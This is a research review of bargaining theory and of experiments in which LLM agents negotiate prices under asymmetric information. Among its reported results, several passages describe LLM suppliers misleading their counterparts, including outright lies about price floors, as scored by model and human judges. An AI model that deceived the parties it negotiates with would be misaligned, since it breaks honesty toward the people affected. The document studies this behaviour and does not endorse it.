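Delay can also make a claim believable, because a bargainer gives something up by waiting. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) let the bargainers choose how long to wait between offers and found equilibria in which a party waits to show that it is in a strong position.

Suppose no buyer has an alternative, and a part that costs the supplier $60 is worth $100 to some buyers and $80 to others. Once the supplier knows which kind of buyer it faces, they split the surplus equally, so a $100 buyer pays $80 and an $80 buyer pays $70. A $100 buyer that pretended to be an $80 buyer would gain $30 instead of $20. But if each day of delay reduces the gain by 10%, waiting four days would leave it with $19.68, so it would rather pay $80 today. An $80 buyer gains $6.56 by waiting four days to pay $70, and nothing by paying $80 now. Only $80 buyers wait,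 so the supplier can infer from the delay that the part is worth $80 to the buyer.

The wait has to last four days no matter how quickly the two sides can exchange offers. Admati and Perry likewise found that the delay doesn't disappear as the minimum time between offers shrinks. A buyer's LLM agent that pauses for a minute before replying therefore shows almost nothing about its principal's position. An urgent buyer may also be unable to wait long enough to be convincing.

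Suppliers can benefit from letting buyers wait. In Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, the seller can stop bargaining and sell on the open market instead. This can limit a low-value buyer's ability to prove its low value by delaying. High-value buyers then don't always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller is worse off than it would be without the open-market option.

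### When silence gives a buyer away

A buyer can also avoid revealing anything through its offers. Ausubel and Deneckere (1992), in *Bargaining and the Right to Remain Silent*, studied a buyer with a secret value who takes turns making offers with a seller. If the rounds are short enough, the buyer never makes a serious offer and simply waits for a price it likes. (The result needs several restrictions on the equilibrium, and the buyer's value must possibly be as low as the seller's cost.)

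Silence is less safe when buyers in a strong position can prove it, for example by showing a written quote. Suppose equal numbers of buyers have limits of $70, $80, $90 and $100, and the supplier sets a price halfway between its $60 cost and the average limit it expects. If everyone stays silent, the average is $85 and the price is $72.50. The $70 buyers show their quotes and pay $65 instead. The average among the silent buyers is now $90 and their price is $75, so the $80 buyers show their quotes and pay $70. The price for silent buyers rises to $77.50, so the $90 buyers show their quotes and pay $75. Only the $100 buyers are still silent, so the supplier can infer their exact limit.

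Economists call this unravelling. It belongs to research on settings where people can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this research to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

Unravelling stops if the supplier thinks some buyers in a strong position have no proof. In the earlier example, the supplier makes one final offer and starts with a 30% estimate that the buyer has no alternative. If every buyer with a quote could show it, the supplier would conclude that a silent buyer had no alternative and ask $100. But if half the quotes are confidential, then of 100 buyers, 35 show a quote, 35 have one they can't show, and 30 have none. A silent buyer then has a 46% chance of having no alternative, and the supplier should still ask $80. At a starting estimate of 60%, a silent buyer would have a 75% chance of having no alternative and the supplier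 should ask $100, so confidentiality protects a weak buyer only if weak buyers are fairly rare. Unravelling also can't start if the buyer's agent can only say that it has a quote, because the supplier has no document to check.

### Deadlines the supplier can't see

Urgency can take the form of a deadline after which the part is worthless to the buyer. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyses software agents that each have a firm, secret deadline and can make or accept offers at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the first deadline arrives, and the agent facing it then gives the other everything. If the buyer has to agree by Friday and the supplier by the following Tuesday, they make no deal until Friday, when the buyer pays $100.

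Neither agent compromises earlier, because offering to do so reveals weakness. An agent that expected to outlast the other would hold out for the whole surplus, so an offer to split it suggests an early deadline. The other agent should then refuse and wait. If it accepts instead, the first agent learns that it offered too much. In most cases the agents' discount factors make no difference, whereas in Rubinstein's model they determine the whole split. The supplier would do just as well without knowing the buyer's deadline, since it only has to wait.

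This result depends on the strong assumption that both agents know the size of the surplus and the probability of each possible deadline, as Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings point out in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*. A supplier that didn't know whether the buyer's limit was $80 or $100 would not know which price captured the whole surplus. In their model, each agent has private beliefs about two possible deadlines and two possible price limits for the other side, and moves towards its own limit as its deadline approaches. The agent with the later deadline still gets the entire surplus, but here the cost of delay also matters. A buyer who expects to outlast the supplier, and loses nothing by waiting, should hold back concessions until the supplier's deadline.

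In theory, a buyer can gain by revealing its deadline. If the buyer has to leave on Friday, Friday is also the supplier's last chance to sell to it. While the deadline is secret, only the buyer knows this, so only the buyer has a reason to give way. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) cites work by Moore showing that people expect to lose by revealing their deadlines, contrary to the theory.

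A party can gain from not knowing when the deadline is. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) studies a party that loses track of time and can't tell whether the last round has arrived. A patient party can reasonably reject a greedy offer because a better one may still come. In one equilibrium, the other side makes greedy offers in every round until the last, when it sometimes makes a fair one.

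### The strength of being unable to concede

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued more generally that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that it will forfeit $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller. Even if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, the most the seller can then get from that buyer is $16,000.

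An agent with fixed instructions can serve the same purpose. Suppose a buyer with no alternative gives its agent a limit of $70 that nobody can change before the talks end. The supplier knows the part is still worth $100 to the buyer, but it can't use that knowledge to get more than $70. It should accept $70, because it earns $10 that way and nothing if it refuses.

The tactic only works if the supplier can see the instructions and believes they are final. A supplier normally can't read the prompt of a buyer's LLM agent, and the agent could say "I'm only authorised to pay $70" whether or not it was true. The supplier could also bypass the agent and call the purchasing manager, much as Schelling's seller could pay the other party to cancel the bet.

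Ignorance can have a similar effect. Schelling notes that a threat can't deter someone who doesn't understand it, and that the other side's final offer can't deter a party known to be unreachable. A buyer that doesn't realise how weak its position is may hold out for a price that a better-informed buyer would give up on. This could be one reason why an informed supplier might do badly in experiments where the buyer doesn't know what the supplier knows.

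But both sides can try to bind themselves. If the buyer commits to paying no more than $70 and the supplier to accepting no less than $90, they lose a $40 surplus. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models this contest by penalizing bargainers who back down from a demand, and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) considers bargainers who can bluff with an ultimatum. That option can help a bargainer, but it can also hurt it by slowing the growth of its reputation for firmness.

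### Why hidden positions lose good trades

Suppliers also lose sales when they can't see a buyer's position. In the $5 bluffing example, 30 of the 40 buyers with a quote go to the rival, although both they and the supplier would have been better off with a sale at $70. A rule fixing the price at $70 would prevent these lost sales in the example, because every buyer is willing to pay at least $80 and the supplier's cost is always $60.

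When it is uncertain whether a buyer and a seller should trade at all, no bargaining rule can produce every worthwhile trade and no others. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value or cost. The result holds when the value and cost are independent and spread over overlapping ranges, with no gaps in either range. Both sides must also take part voluntarily once they know their own figures, and no outsider can add money.

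A buyer will reveal a high limit only if doing so doesn't raise the price it pays, and a supplier will reveal a low cost only if doing so doesn't lower the price it receives. One way to meet both conditions is to charge the buyer the supplier's cost and pay the supplier the buyer's limit. With a cost of $60 and a limit of $100, the buyer pays $60, the supplier receives $100, and someone else has to provide the missing $40. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result means that no cleverer scheme can remove the need for a subsidy.

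Under the midpoint rule, with supplier costs and buyer limits spread evenly between $20 and $100, the equilibrium bids and asks from the previous section produce a trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the supplier's cost by at least $20. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail. These are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the total possible gain is lost. No other rule that meets the theorem's conditions does better on average.

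According to Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, the parties can get around the theorem by committing to a suitable rule before they learn their own figures, or by proving their figures to each other. Mao, Paes Leme and Wang found that if both sides can disclose verifiable evidence, the best way of communicating produces every worthwhile trade.

People sometimes do better than the theorem allows, even when they can't prove what they say. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 experiment by Valley and colleagues in which people who could talk while bargaining captured more of the possible gains than the theoretical maximum. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

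## Experiments that tell the supplier the buyer's exact limit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues told LLM suppliers the buyer's exact limit, and the suppliers sold for less than when they knew only a range. In theory, a supplier that knows the limit and makes the offers should ask for a price just below it and hold that price.

### Five models bargaining with themselves

The negotiations concern ten cheap everyday goods, including a loaf of bread, a kilogram of rice and a six-pack of bottled water. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a short scenario and a price band for each. Before every negotiation, the simulation draws the supplier's cost at random from the lower half of the band and the buyer's limit from the upper half, so a profitable price always exists. For example, a band from $40 to $120 would put the cost between $40 and $80 and the limit between $80 and $120. The supplier's cost of $60 and the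 buyer's limit of $100 in the running example are the midpoints of those ranges.

There are four conditions: both agents know the other's figure, only the supplier does, only the buyer does, or neither does. An agent that doesn't know the other's figure knows the range it comes from. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. None had extra training in bargaining. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself 80 times per condition, eight times for each good.

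The agents make simultaneous offers under the midpoint rule for up to six rounds, with no penalty for waiting. An informed supplier could therefore hold a high price into the last round without losing anything, as long as the buyer kept bargaining.

### The side that knows more gets less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues report a "seller advantage", the supplier's share of the surplus minus the buyer's, so an equal split gives zero. When only the supplier knew the buyer's limit, its advantage was −0.41 with both Claude models and −0.33 with GPT-5.2. Qwen3.5-9B (−0.17) and GPT-5.5 (−0.19) came closer to an equal split. When only the buyer knew the supplier's limit, the supplier's advantage was between +0.25 and +0.36. In the running example, −0.41 corresponds to a price of about $72 and +0.36 to about $87.

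Their price data also give the supplier's share of the surplus in all four conditions:

| Model | Both know | Neither knows | Only the supplier knows | Only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 47% | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 47% | 29% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 51% | 33% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 56% | 41% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 60% | 42% | 65% |

Compared with negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit, the supplier's share of the surplus when only it knew was 15 points lower with GPT-5.5 and 18 points lower with each of the other four models. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B look less affected in the headline figures mainly because their suppliers got a larger share when neither side knew. Knowing the supplier's limit also lowered the buyer's share, by 5 to 21 points depending on the model.

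A loss of this kind is hard to square with good play. The buyer doesn't know that the supplier is informed, so the supplier could behave exactly as if it weren't and get the price an uninformed supplier gets. (The comparison isn't perfect. When neither side knows, the buyer's prompt also mentions that the supplier has only a range, and this sentence is missing when the supplier is informed.)

The informed suppliers' loss came from low sale prices rather than failed negotiations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues count a negotiation without a deal as a gain of zero for both agents, and the average gain per agent was still about half the surplus for every model, so nearly all the negotiations must have ended in a deal.

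### How the opening offers move the price

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also analysed every offer in the 1,600 negotiations and measured each one as a fraction of the surplus. The table applies the averages for the five models to a supplier whose cost is $60 and a buyer whose limit is $100.

| Who knows the other's limit | Supplier's first and last ask | Buyer's first and last bid | Midpoint of the last offers |
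|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $95, $78 | $65, $79 | $79 |
| Only the supplier | $93, $73 | $48, $74 | $74 |
| Only the buyer | $118, $85 | $68, $88 | $86 |

An uninformed buyer opens at $48, well below the supplier's cost. It can't tell that this is too low, because for all it knows the cost is $40. The $48 offer is a fifth of the way from $40 to $80, which matches the typical uninformed agent, who opened about a fifth of the way into the other side's range, starting from the end that favored it. Uninformed buyers opened below the supplier's true cost in 66% of negotiations, and uninformed suppliers opened above the buyer's true limit in 71%. When both sides were informed, only 5% to 7% of openings were beyond the other side's true cost or limit.

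The informed supplier opens at $93, a price the buyer could pay. It then comes down by $20, compared with $17 when both sides are informed. This is the opposite of the theoretical advice for a supplier that is certain of the buyer's limit. The uninformed buyer concedes even more, $26, but it starts so far away that it finishes in a better position.

In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a supplier did well with an opening price it chose without knowing the buyer's limit. Both agents were copies of Opus 4.7, and neither knew the other's cost or limit. The supplier, whose cost was $1.32, planned to start near the top of the buyer's possible range and concede slowly, so it asked $3.20. The buyer's limit was $2.64. They settled on $2.30, which gave the supplier 74% of the surplus. If the supplier had known the limit and opened at the average level for informed suppliers, it would have asked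 about $2.40.

Knowing the supplier's cost similarly led a buyer to open less aggressively in a negotiation over bottled water. The buyer, Sonnet 4.6, knew that the cost was $3.03 but still opened with a bid of $3.50. The supplier, which knew only a range, asked for $4.75. The buyer paid $4.10.

In the screening models, an ask above the buyer's limit only wastes a round, but these LLM buyers treat it as an anchor. Going by the averages in the table, the final price moves a little over half as much as the midpoint between the two opening offers. The agents often propose to split the difference. But the middle of two offers is the middle of the surplus only if both offers are equally far from it. An informed supplier has the figures to calculate that an even split is $80, and it still lets a bid of $48 pull the price down to $74.

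The differences between models fit this account. When only the supplier was informed, Sonnet 4.6 buyers opened lower than when both sides were informed, by 56% of the surplus, and Sonnet suppliers got only 29% of the surplus. Qwen3.5-9B buyers opened lower by just 19%, and Qwen suppliers got 42%. The other three models mostly fall in between, in the expected order. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but a supplier does seem to lose more when the buyer opens lower.

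The buyer's boldness comes from ignorance, which can strengthen a bargainer, as Schelling pointed out.

### What the messages add

The agents' messages could account for part of the informed supplier's low price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this by rerunning GPT-5.2 without the message field, so that the agents exchanged only prices. The informed supplier's price was then 9.5% of the surplus below the even split, compared with 17.8% when the agents could send messages. In the running example, removing messages raises the price from about $73 to about $76.

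About half of the shortfall therefore remains when the agents can't send messages, as we would expect if opening offers cause much of it. The other half depends on the messages, but we can't tell why from this experiment. The supplier may be talking itself into a lower price, or the buyer may be arguing well. Removing the messages made no significant difference in the other three conditions, and the researchers didn't run the test on the other four models.

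The rerun also gives some idea of how noisy these figures are. With messages allowed and only the buyer informed, GPT-5.2's prices exceeded the even split by 7.3% of the surplus in the rerun, compared with 12.6% in the main experiment, which used the same goods and the same number of trials.

Informed agents did try to gain an advantage through what they said. In one negotiation over rice, a supplier with a cost of $1.29 called $1.95, a 51% markup, a fair price. The researchers had GPT-5.2 score honesty from 0 to 4, using the public messages, both true limits and the price ranges. An agent scores 0 if it lies outright about its own limit, 1 if it misleads without technically lying, 2 if it neither misleads the other side nor volunteers anything, 3 if it is fairly open about its limit, and 4 if it helps the other side against its own interest.

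The judge's scores for informed suppliers averaged 1.09 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.04 for Opus 4.7. Across all the conditions it scored, the average was 1.11 for Opus, 1.23 for Sonnet and about 1.36 for each of the other three models. Some of this is ordinary sales talk, and few people would call a shopkeeper a liar for describing a 51% markup as fair. The Opus supplier in the bread negotiation was more plainly misleading when it said it couldn't go below $2.30, about a dollar more than its real floor. That supplier didn't know the buyer's limit, and Opus suppliers averaged 0.96 when neither side knew the other's limit, so agents can mislead without secret knowledge.

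A second scale measured credulity, or how far an agent trusts what the other side says. GPT-5.2 generally scored the uninformed agents in the one-sided conditions at 2 or slightly above, where 2 means that an agent weighs claims critically and 3 that it tends to accept them. Credulous buyers can't explain the low prices, because a buyer that believed a supplier's exaggerated cost would pay more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side's claims weren't believable enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's opening offer makes no claim to scrutinize. The offers are consistent with this, since a supplier can dispute whether cheaper rice is available nearby but can't dispute the truth of a $48 bid.

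### Whether the honesty scores are reliable

Some of the transcripts GPT-5.2 judged were its own, so the researchers had Claude Fable 5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 also score 640 of the negotiations. Fable and GLM agreed with each other on honesty much more than either agreed with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 gave suppliers a score of 1 in 78% of cases and a score of 0 in only 3%, while Fable found outright lies in 25% of cases and GLM in 13%. GPT-5.2 also rated its own suppliers about 0.3 points more honest than Fable did.

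One of the researchers then rated 20 negotiations without seeing the models' scores. The researcher's ratings matched Fable's exactly 56% of the time, GLM's 44% and GPT-5.2's 27%, and were stricter on average than those of all three models. The researchers had picked 15 of the 20 negotiations because the models disagreed about them, so these rates probably understate how often a person and a model would agree on a typical one.

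GLM also rescored every negotiation behind the published figures. Informed agents again scored well below 2 for all five models, and Opus 4.7 was again the least honest, at 1.07. The claim that informed agents mislead therefore holds with either judge, but the finer rankings differ between judges. GLM rated GPT-5.5 clearly the most honest of the five, whereas GPT-5.2 had rated it level with two others. The evidence on credulity is even weaker, because GLM scored the uninformed buyers of three models slightly below 2.

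### What depends on the rules

In this experiment, not knowing the other side's limit carries unusually little risk. Every supplier's cost is below every buyer's limit, so a deal is always possible, and an agent can open with a price the other side could not accept with little risk of ending the talks. In a market where half of all pairings have no profitable price, a supplier that received a bid of $48 might reasonably conclude that the buyer was not worth negotiating with.

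The ranges also give both sides an obvious price. Costs run from $40 to $80 and limits from $80 to $120, so every supplier can sell at $80 and every buyer can pay it. If both write down $80, neither can do better by changing its own price, whatever the exact cost and limit are. Under these rules, even a perfect bargainer may gain nothing from learning that the buyer's limit is $100, as long as the buyer keeps bidding $80. The same knowledge would be worth a lot to a supplier making one final offer. A supplier with a cost of $60 that knows only the range should ask $90, which three in four buyers would accept, for an expected profit of $22.50. If it knew each buyer's limit, it would earn $40 on average.

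Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare prices with the Nash bargaining solution, which here is the even split, rather than with an equilibrium of their own rules. Nash derived this solution from conditions that a reasonable agreement should satisfy, without considering who can make which offer or when. Many other prices are equilibria when offers are simultaneous, so a price of $74 is not necessarily a mistake. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also write that standard theory predicts the informed party will capture most of the surplus, but the theorems they cite are about a party that knows its own value or cost. The drop of 15 to 18 points when the supplier becomes informed is better evidence of a mistake, because measuring it requires no benchmark.

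If the range determines how low the buyer opens, narrowing it should help the supplier. Under the one-fifth pattern, a buyer that knew the cost was between $55 and $65 would open at about $57, which would pull the price down much less. The researchers left this test for later work. They also tested the five models only on goods costing a few dollars, and the models may have learned the normal prices of such goods in training.

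A bigger limitation is that each model negotiates only against itself. When an informed supplier does poorly, the model may be using its knowledge badly as the supplier or coping well without any as the buyer, and the results can't separate the two. Sonnet's informed suppliers might do much better against Qwen's buyers. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in TERMS-Bench by having the agent face a simulated opponent whose strategy the experimenters know.

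Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, behaved differently. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used it without step-by-step reasoning, as the starting point for their training runs. Its suppliers got more than half of the surplus in every condition, with 56% when both sides were informed, 61% when only the supplier was, and 66% when neither was, so the information may still have reduced their share slightly. In one negotiation over salt, the Qwen3-8B buyer opened by bidding its exact limit of $6.17 instead of anchoring the price lower, and the supplier took 80% of the surplus in the first round. When the same researchers trained this model's suppliers for profit, the suppliers pushed prices up, so the rules don't prevent an informed supplier from profiting.

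### Other rules and other kinds of knowledge

Simultaneous offers are unusual in real negotiations. In most other experiments the two sides take turns, including those in which Erdogan and colleagues inform one side at a time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried alternating offers in preliminary runs and found the results "qualitatively similar", but give no figures.

An older experiment with alternating offers found the opposite. Deng and colleagues told both Gemini agents to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price, and had the supplier make the first offer. The supplier took about 78% of the surplus when both sides knew both limits, and about half when only the buyer knew them. In the later experiment, going from both sides knowing the limits to only the buyer knowing them raised the supplier's share for all five models.

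Different opening offers might explain why the two results differ. Deng and colleagues told their uninformed supplier its own cost of $1,000 but gave it no range for the buyer's limit. In their sample conversations, which come from a different condition, the supplier opens at $2,000. The averages above come from buyers with limits of $2,000 to $2,900, so if the hurried suppliers opened at a similar price, they asked for no more than the buyer could pay, and often much less. They would then have opened too low because they didn't know the limit, whereas suppliers given a range open too high. This explanation is a guess, and the two experiments also differ in their models and prompts. Deng and colleagues never informed the supplier alone, so their experiment doesn't directly test how knowing the buyer's limit affects a supplier's results.

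In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce did inform only the supplier, in a more complicated sale. They had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, but not its exact limit. It also received advice on exploiting the list, such as demanding something in return for each concession and leaving the other side just enough to accept.

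Scores ranged from 0, where an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%. The seller's drop is less than twice its statistical error, and in a repeat with DeepSeek-R1 the buyer again gained 0.07 but the seller lost only 0.016. We can be fairly confident that the knowledge didn't help the seller, but less confident that it hurt.

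In their written reasoning, informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, which rules out the explanation that the seller had failed to take in the information. But sellers used the list of the buyer's priorities as a guide to what the buyer would like, and tended to move towards it without gaining anything on their own priorities in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would demand. Among informed agents, this raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and left the deals no more efficient.

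The final price of the car depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price. It followed the first price proposed much more closely, and the same was true for the bread and the bottled water.

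## Experiments that give the supplier a hint instead of a figure

A supplier is less likely to know that a buyer's limit is exactly $100 than to know that the buyer badly wants the part or cares more about delivery than price. Erdogan and colleagues compared a vague hint with the exact figure in the same negotiations, and found that how much knowing the figure helps depends on who makes the offers.

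### Who makes the offer

They drew costs and limits at random between $20 and $100 and kept 15 pairs with a profitable price: five with a surplus of up to $15, five between $15 and $35, and five above $35. Ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI bargained over each pair against copies of themselves. The seller opened half the negotiations and the buyer opened the rest. The hint was the verifier's confirmation that a profitable price exists. The researchers also told the agents that they would get no extra reward for agreeing or for being fair.

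With only two messages, this hint doesn't change the price a perfectly rational seller should ask. A seller with a cost of $60 that knows only the range should ask $80, halfway between its cost and the highest possible limit. Learning that the buyer's limit is above $60 doubles the chance of a sale at every price the seller might ask (from 25% to 50% at $80), so $80 is still the best choice. Among buyers with limits above $60, a seller that asks $80 earns $10 on average, while one that knows each buyer's exact limit can earn $20.

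When the LLM sellers made the only offer, all ten models had a higher average gain with the buyer's exact limit than with the hint, even when the buyer knew only the range. When the buyer made the only offer, knowing the limit left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten models. Knowing the limit can't help a seller who can only accept or reject, and it could hurt if the seller refuses a small profit because it knows the buyer could pay more. The buyers may also have bid less because they no longer had the hint in this condition.

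Erdogan and colleagues report the seller's share of the surplus for GPT-5.1 in completed sales where both sides had the same information. The prices in brackets are calculated from these shares, using a seller's cost of $60 and a buyer's limit of $100.

| Model and message limit | What both sides know | Seller's share if the seller opens | Seller's share if the buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages | A profitable price exists | 68.8% ($88) | 27.4% ($71) |
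| GPT-5.1, two messages | Exact cost and limit | 97.3% ($99) | 0.4% ($60) |
| GPT-5.1, six messages | Exact cost and limit | 74.5% ($90) | 32.6% ($73) |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Exact cost and limit | 98.7% ($99) | 17.4% ($67) |

With two messages, GPT-5.1's results are very close to the theory. For a seller that has a cost of $60 and only the hint, the best price is $80. The buyers who accept have limits between $80 and $100, so the seller's $20 profit is between half the surplus and all of it, and averages 69%. The same calculation gives 69% for any other cost, and 31% for a seller that receives the buyer's best bid. With exact knowledge, whoever makes the offer should get almost everything. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, so some of this agreement may be luck, but an LLM can evidently use exact knowledge of a buyer's limit when it makes the only offer.

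### Longer talks and the last offer

Most models split the surplus more evenly when they had more messages. Erdogan and colleagues measure this with a score of 4x(1 − x), where x is the seller's share, so an even split scores 1 and a split that gives one side everything scores 0. When both sides knew the exact figures, going from two messages to six raised the average score in completed sales from 0.24 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. A score of 0.06 means a split of about 98 to 2, and 0.83 means about 71 to 29. The exception was Grok 4.7. With six messages, its sellers still took nearly everything when they went first, and its buyers took 83% when they went first.

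Grok 4.7 behaved as theory predicts. With six messages, the opener sends the first, third and fifth, and the sixth can only accept or reject, so the opener makes the last offer. Neither side loses anything by waiting in this experiment. A seller that opens and knows the buyer's limit is $100 could therefore hold its price at $99 until the fifth message, when the buyer has to accept or get nothing. By this reasoning the opener should do equally well with two, four or six messages, so the models that moved towards an even split gave up an advantage they still had.

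This also means that the experiment can't separate the effect of making the first offer from the effect of making the last one. In theory, a supplier that opens but lets the buyer make the last offer would be in the opposite position, but none of the negotiations here test that.

GPT-5.1 used its last offer more aggressively when it knew the exact figures. In six-message negotiations between two copies of the model, 17 of 30 reached a final offer on the fifth message, compared with 5 of 30 when both sides had only the hint. The agent demanded more for itself than in its previous proposal in 13 of those 17, compared with 2 of the 5 with the hint. Raising a demand as time runs out, instead of conceding in steps, makes sense if the agent knows what the other side can pay.

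Agents also reached more agreements when they had exact figures instead of a hint. At six messages, copies of Grok 4.7 agreed in 80% of negotiations with the hint and in all of them with the exact figures. At four messages, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 70% to 93%. An agent with only the hint knows that a profitable price exists but not what it is, which matters most when the surplus is small. In one negotiation between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the seller's cost was $35 and the buyer's limit was $41.40. The seller, which had the hint, asked for $70 and then $55. The buyer agreed to $55 even though its private notes showed a loss of $13.60, but the software blocked the sale. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 5 of 90 negotiations with the hint and in none with the exact figures.

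The researchers also paired four different models with one another, which avoids some of the problems of a model bargaining with itself. With six messages and a small surplus, exact knowledge on both sides improved the average score, which counts a failed sale as zero, for all six pairings. With a large surplus, it lowered the score for the three pairings that included GPT-5.1. All the main runs used a low reasoning setting, and the error estimates don't cover how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

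Informed sellers also did well in a related one-round auction, in which three buyers and three sellers each wrote down one price and matched pairs traded under the midpoint rule. When only the sellers knew everyone's exact figures, their share of the gains rose for all four models tested. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the reverse under that rule, but their agents had up to six rounds, so a low opening bid could pull the price down over time. The buyers in the auction also knew that the sellers were better informed, which may have made them bid more cautiously. A larger share doesn't guarantee a larger profit, because higher asks can also prevent sales.

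### A list of the buyer's priorities

The car sellers studied by Cosentino and colleagues received a more detailed hint, a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. The list showed which direction the buyer preferred on each of the ten terms and whether the buyer considered that term critical, important or flexible. A buyer who considers fast delivery critical is in effect in a hurry, but the results don't separate these buyers from the others.

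The buyer's gain of 0.07 when only the seller had the list may be misleading, because the researchers may have averaged only over completed deals, as they did in a follow-up experiment. If so, counting each failed negotiation as zero leaves the buyer's score almost unchanged (0.57 without the list and 0.56 with it), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. But failure rates were noisy. When neither side had a list, 13% of negotiations failed in the main experiment and only 5% in the follow-up. That difference is about as large as the rise from 13% to 22% when the seller had the list.

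To find out why the list didn't help, Cosentino and colleagues had another LLM read each agent's private reasoning and extract what the agent believed the other side wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's true top five preferences and the right direction. Informed agents reached roughly 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, though sellers improved more slowly than buyers.

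The researchers then compared each new offer with the agent's previous one, using two measures:

concession: c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

own gain: g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) × Δ

Δ is the change in a term, and d is +1 or −1 depending on which way the agent thinks the other side wants that term to move. The first sum covers the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. The second covers the K terms most important to the agent, and sign(θ) is +1 or −1 depending on which way the agent wants each one to move.

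Suppose the seller's three priorities are a high price, a low trade-in allowance and a large down payment, and it believes the buyer wants a low price and fast delivery. If the seller lowers the price by 10% of its range and the delivery time by 20%, its concession is 0.3 and its own gain is −0.1/3, or about −0.03. If it offers the same faster delivery in return for a 10% lower trade-in allowance, its concession is 0.2 and its own gain is about +0.03. A good negotiator would make offers like the second, where both numbers are positive.

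When the agents conceded, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. Each side got the least in return for its concessions when it alone had the list. A negative average alone is weak evidence, because lowering the price always goes against the seller's interest. Comparing informed with uninformed agents is better evidence, since both have to concede to reach a deal.

The final contracts show the same missed trades. When the two sides wanted different options for a term such as the interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return; the average difference was less than $1,000. Price made up only 17% of what mattered to buyers, and terms with a fixed set of options made up more than half, so a seller could have granted the buyer's favourite interior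 and charged more for the car.

The close link between the first price proposed and the final price comes from 123 negotiations over a sedan. Nobody chose the opening prices at random, so this correlation doesn't prove that they caused the result. But a seller who used the list well would charge more to a buyer who cared little about price, and the data show little sign of this. (The 123 negotiations include some in which the seller had no list.)

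When both agents had to use a template to write down a trade before each offer, their plans were reasonable individually but didn't fit together. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Among informed agents, the seller's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.46 and the buyer's fell from 0.73 to 0.70, changes small enough to be chance. Since both sides used the template, we can't tell whether it would help an informed seller against a buyer without it.

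Some of the sellers' generosity may also come from their instructions. Cosentino and colleagues told both agents that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider offers that seemed reasonable, whereas Erdogan and colleagues told their agents to care only about money.

### Working out the buyer's position from its behaviour

An agent with a list in its prompt only has to repeat it, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether it could work out a buyer's position by itself. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability with TERMS-Bench. Thirteen LLMs each bargained 900 times as the buyer and 900 times as the seller, with at most ten rounds per negotiation. Their opponent was a simulation that set its prices by a fixed rule, and another LLM put its moves into words.

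Under that rule, the opponent's offers contain a lot of information about its limit. Each round, a simulated buyer moves part of the way from its last bid to its limit, and it moves further if it is urgent or conciliatory. Suppose it always moves a quarter of the remaining distance. A buyer with a limit of $100 that starts at $60 then bids $70 and $77.50. Each step is three quarters of the one before, so if the steps went on forever they would add up to

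$10 / (1 − 0.75) = $40

A supplier that knew the rule could infer the $100 limit from three bids. The agents' task is harder because they don't know the rule, the bids include random noise, and the buyer raises its bid by less after an agent makes a large concession.

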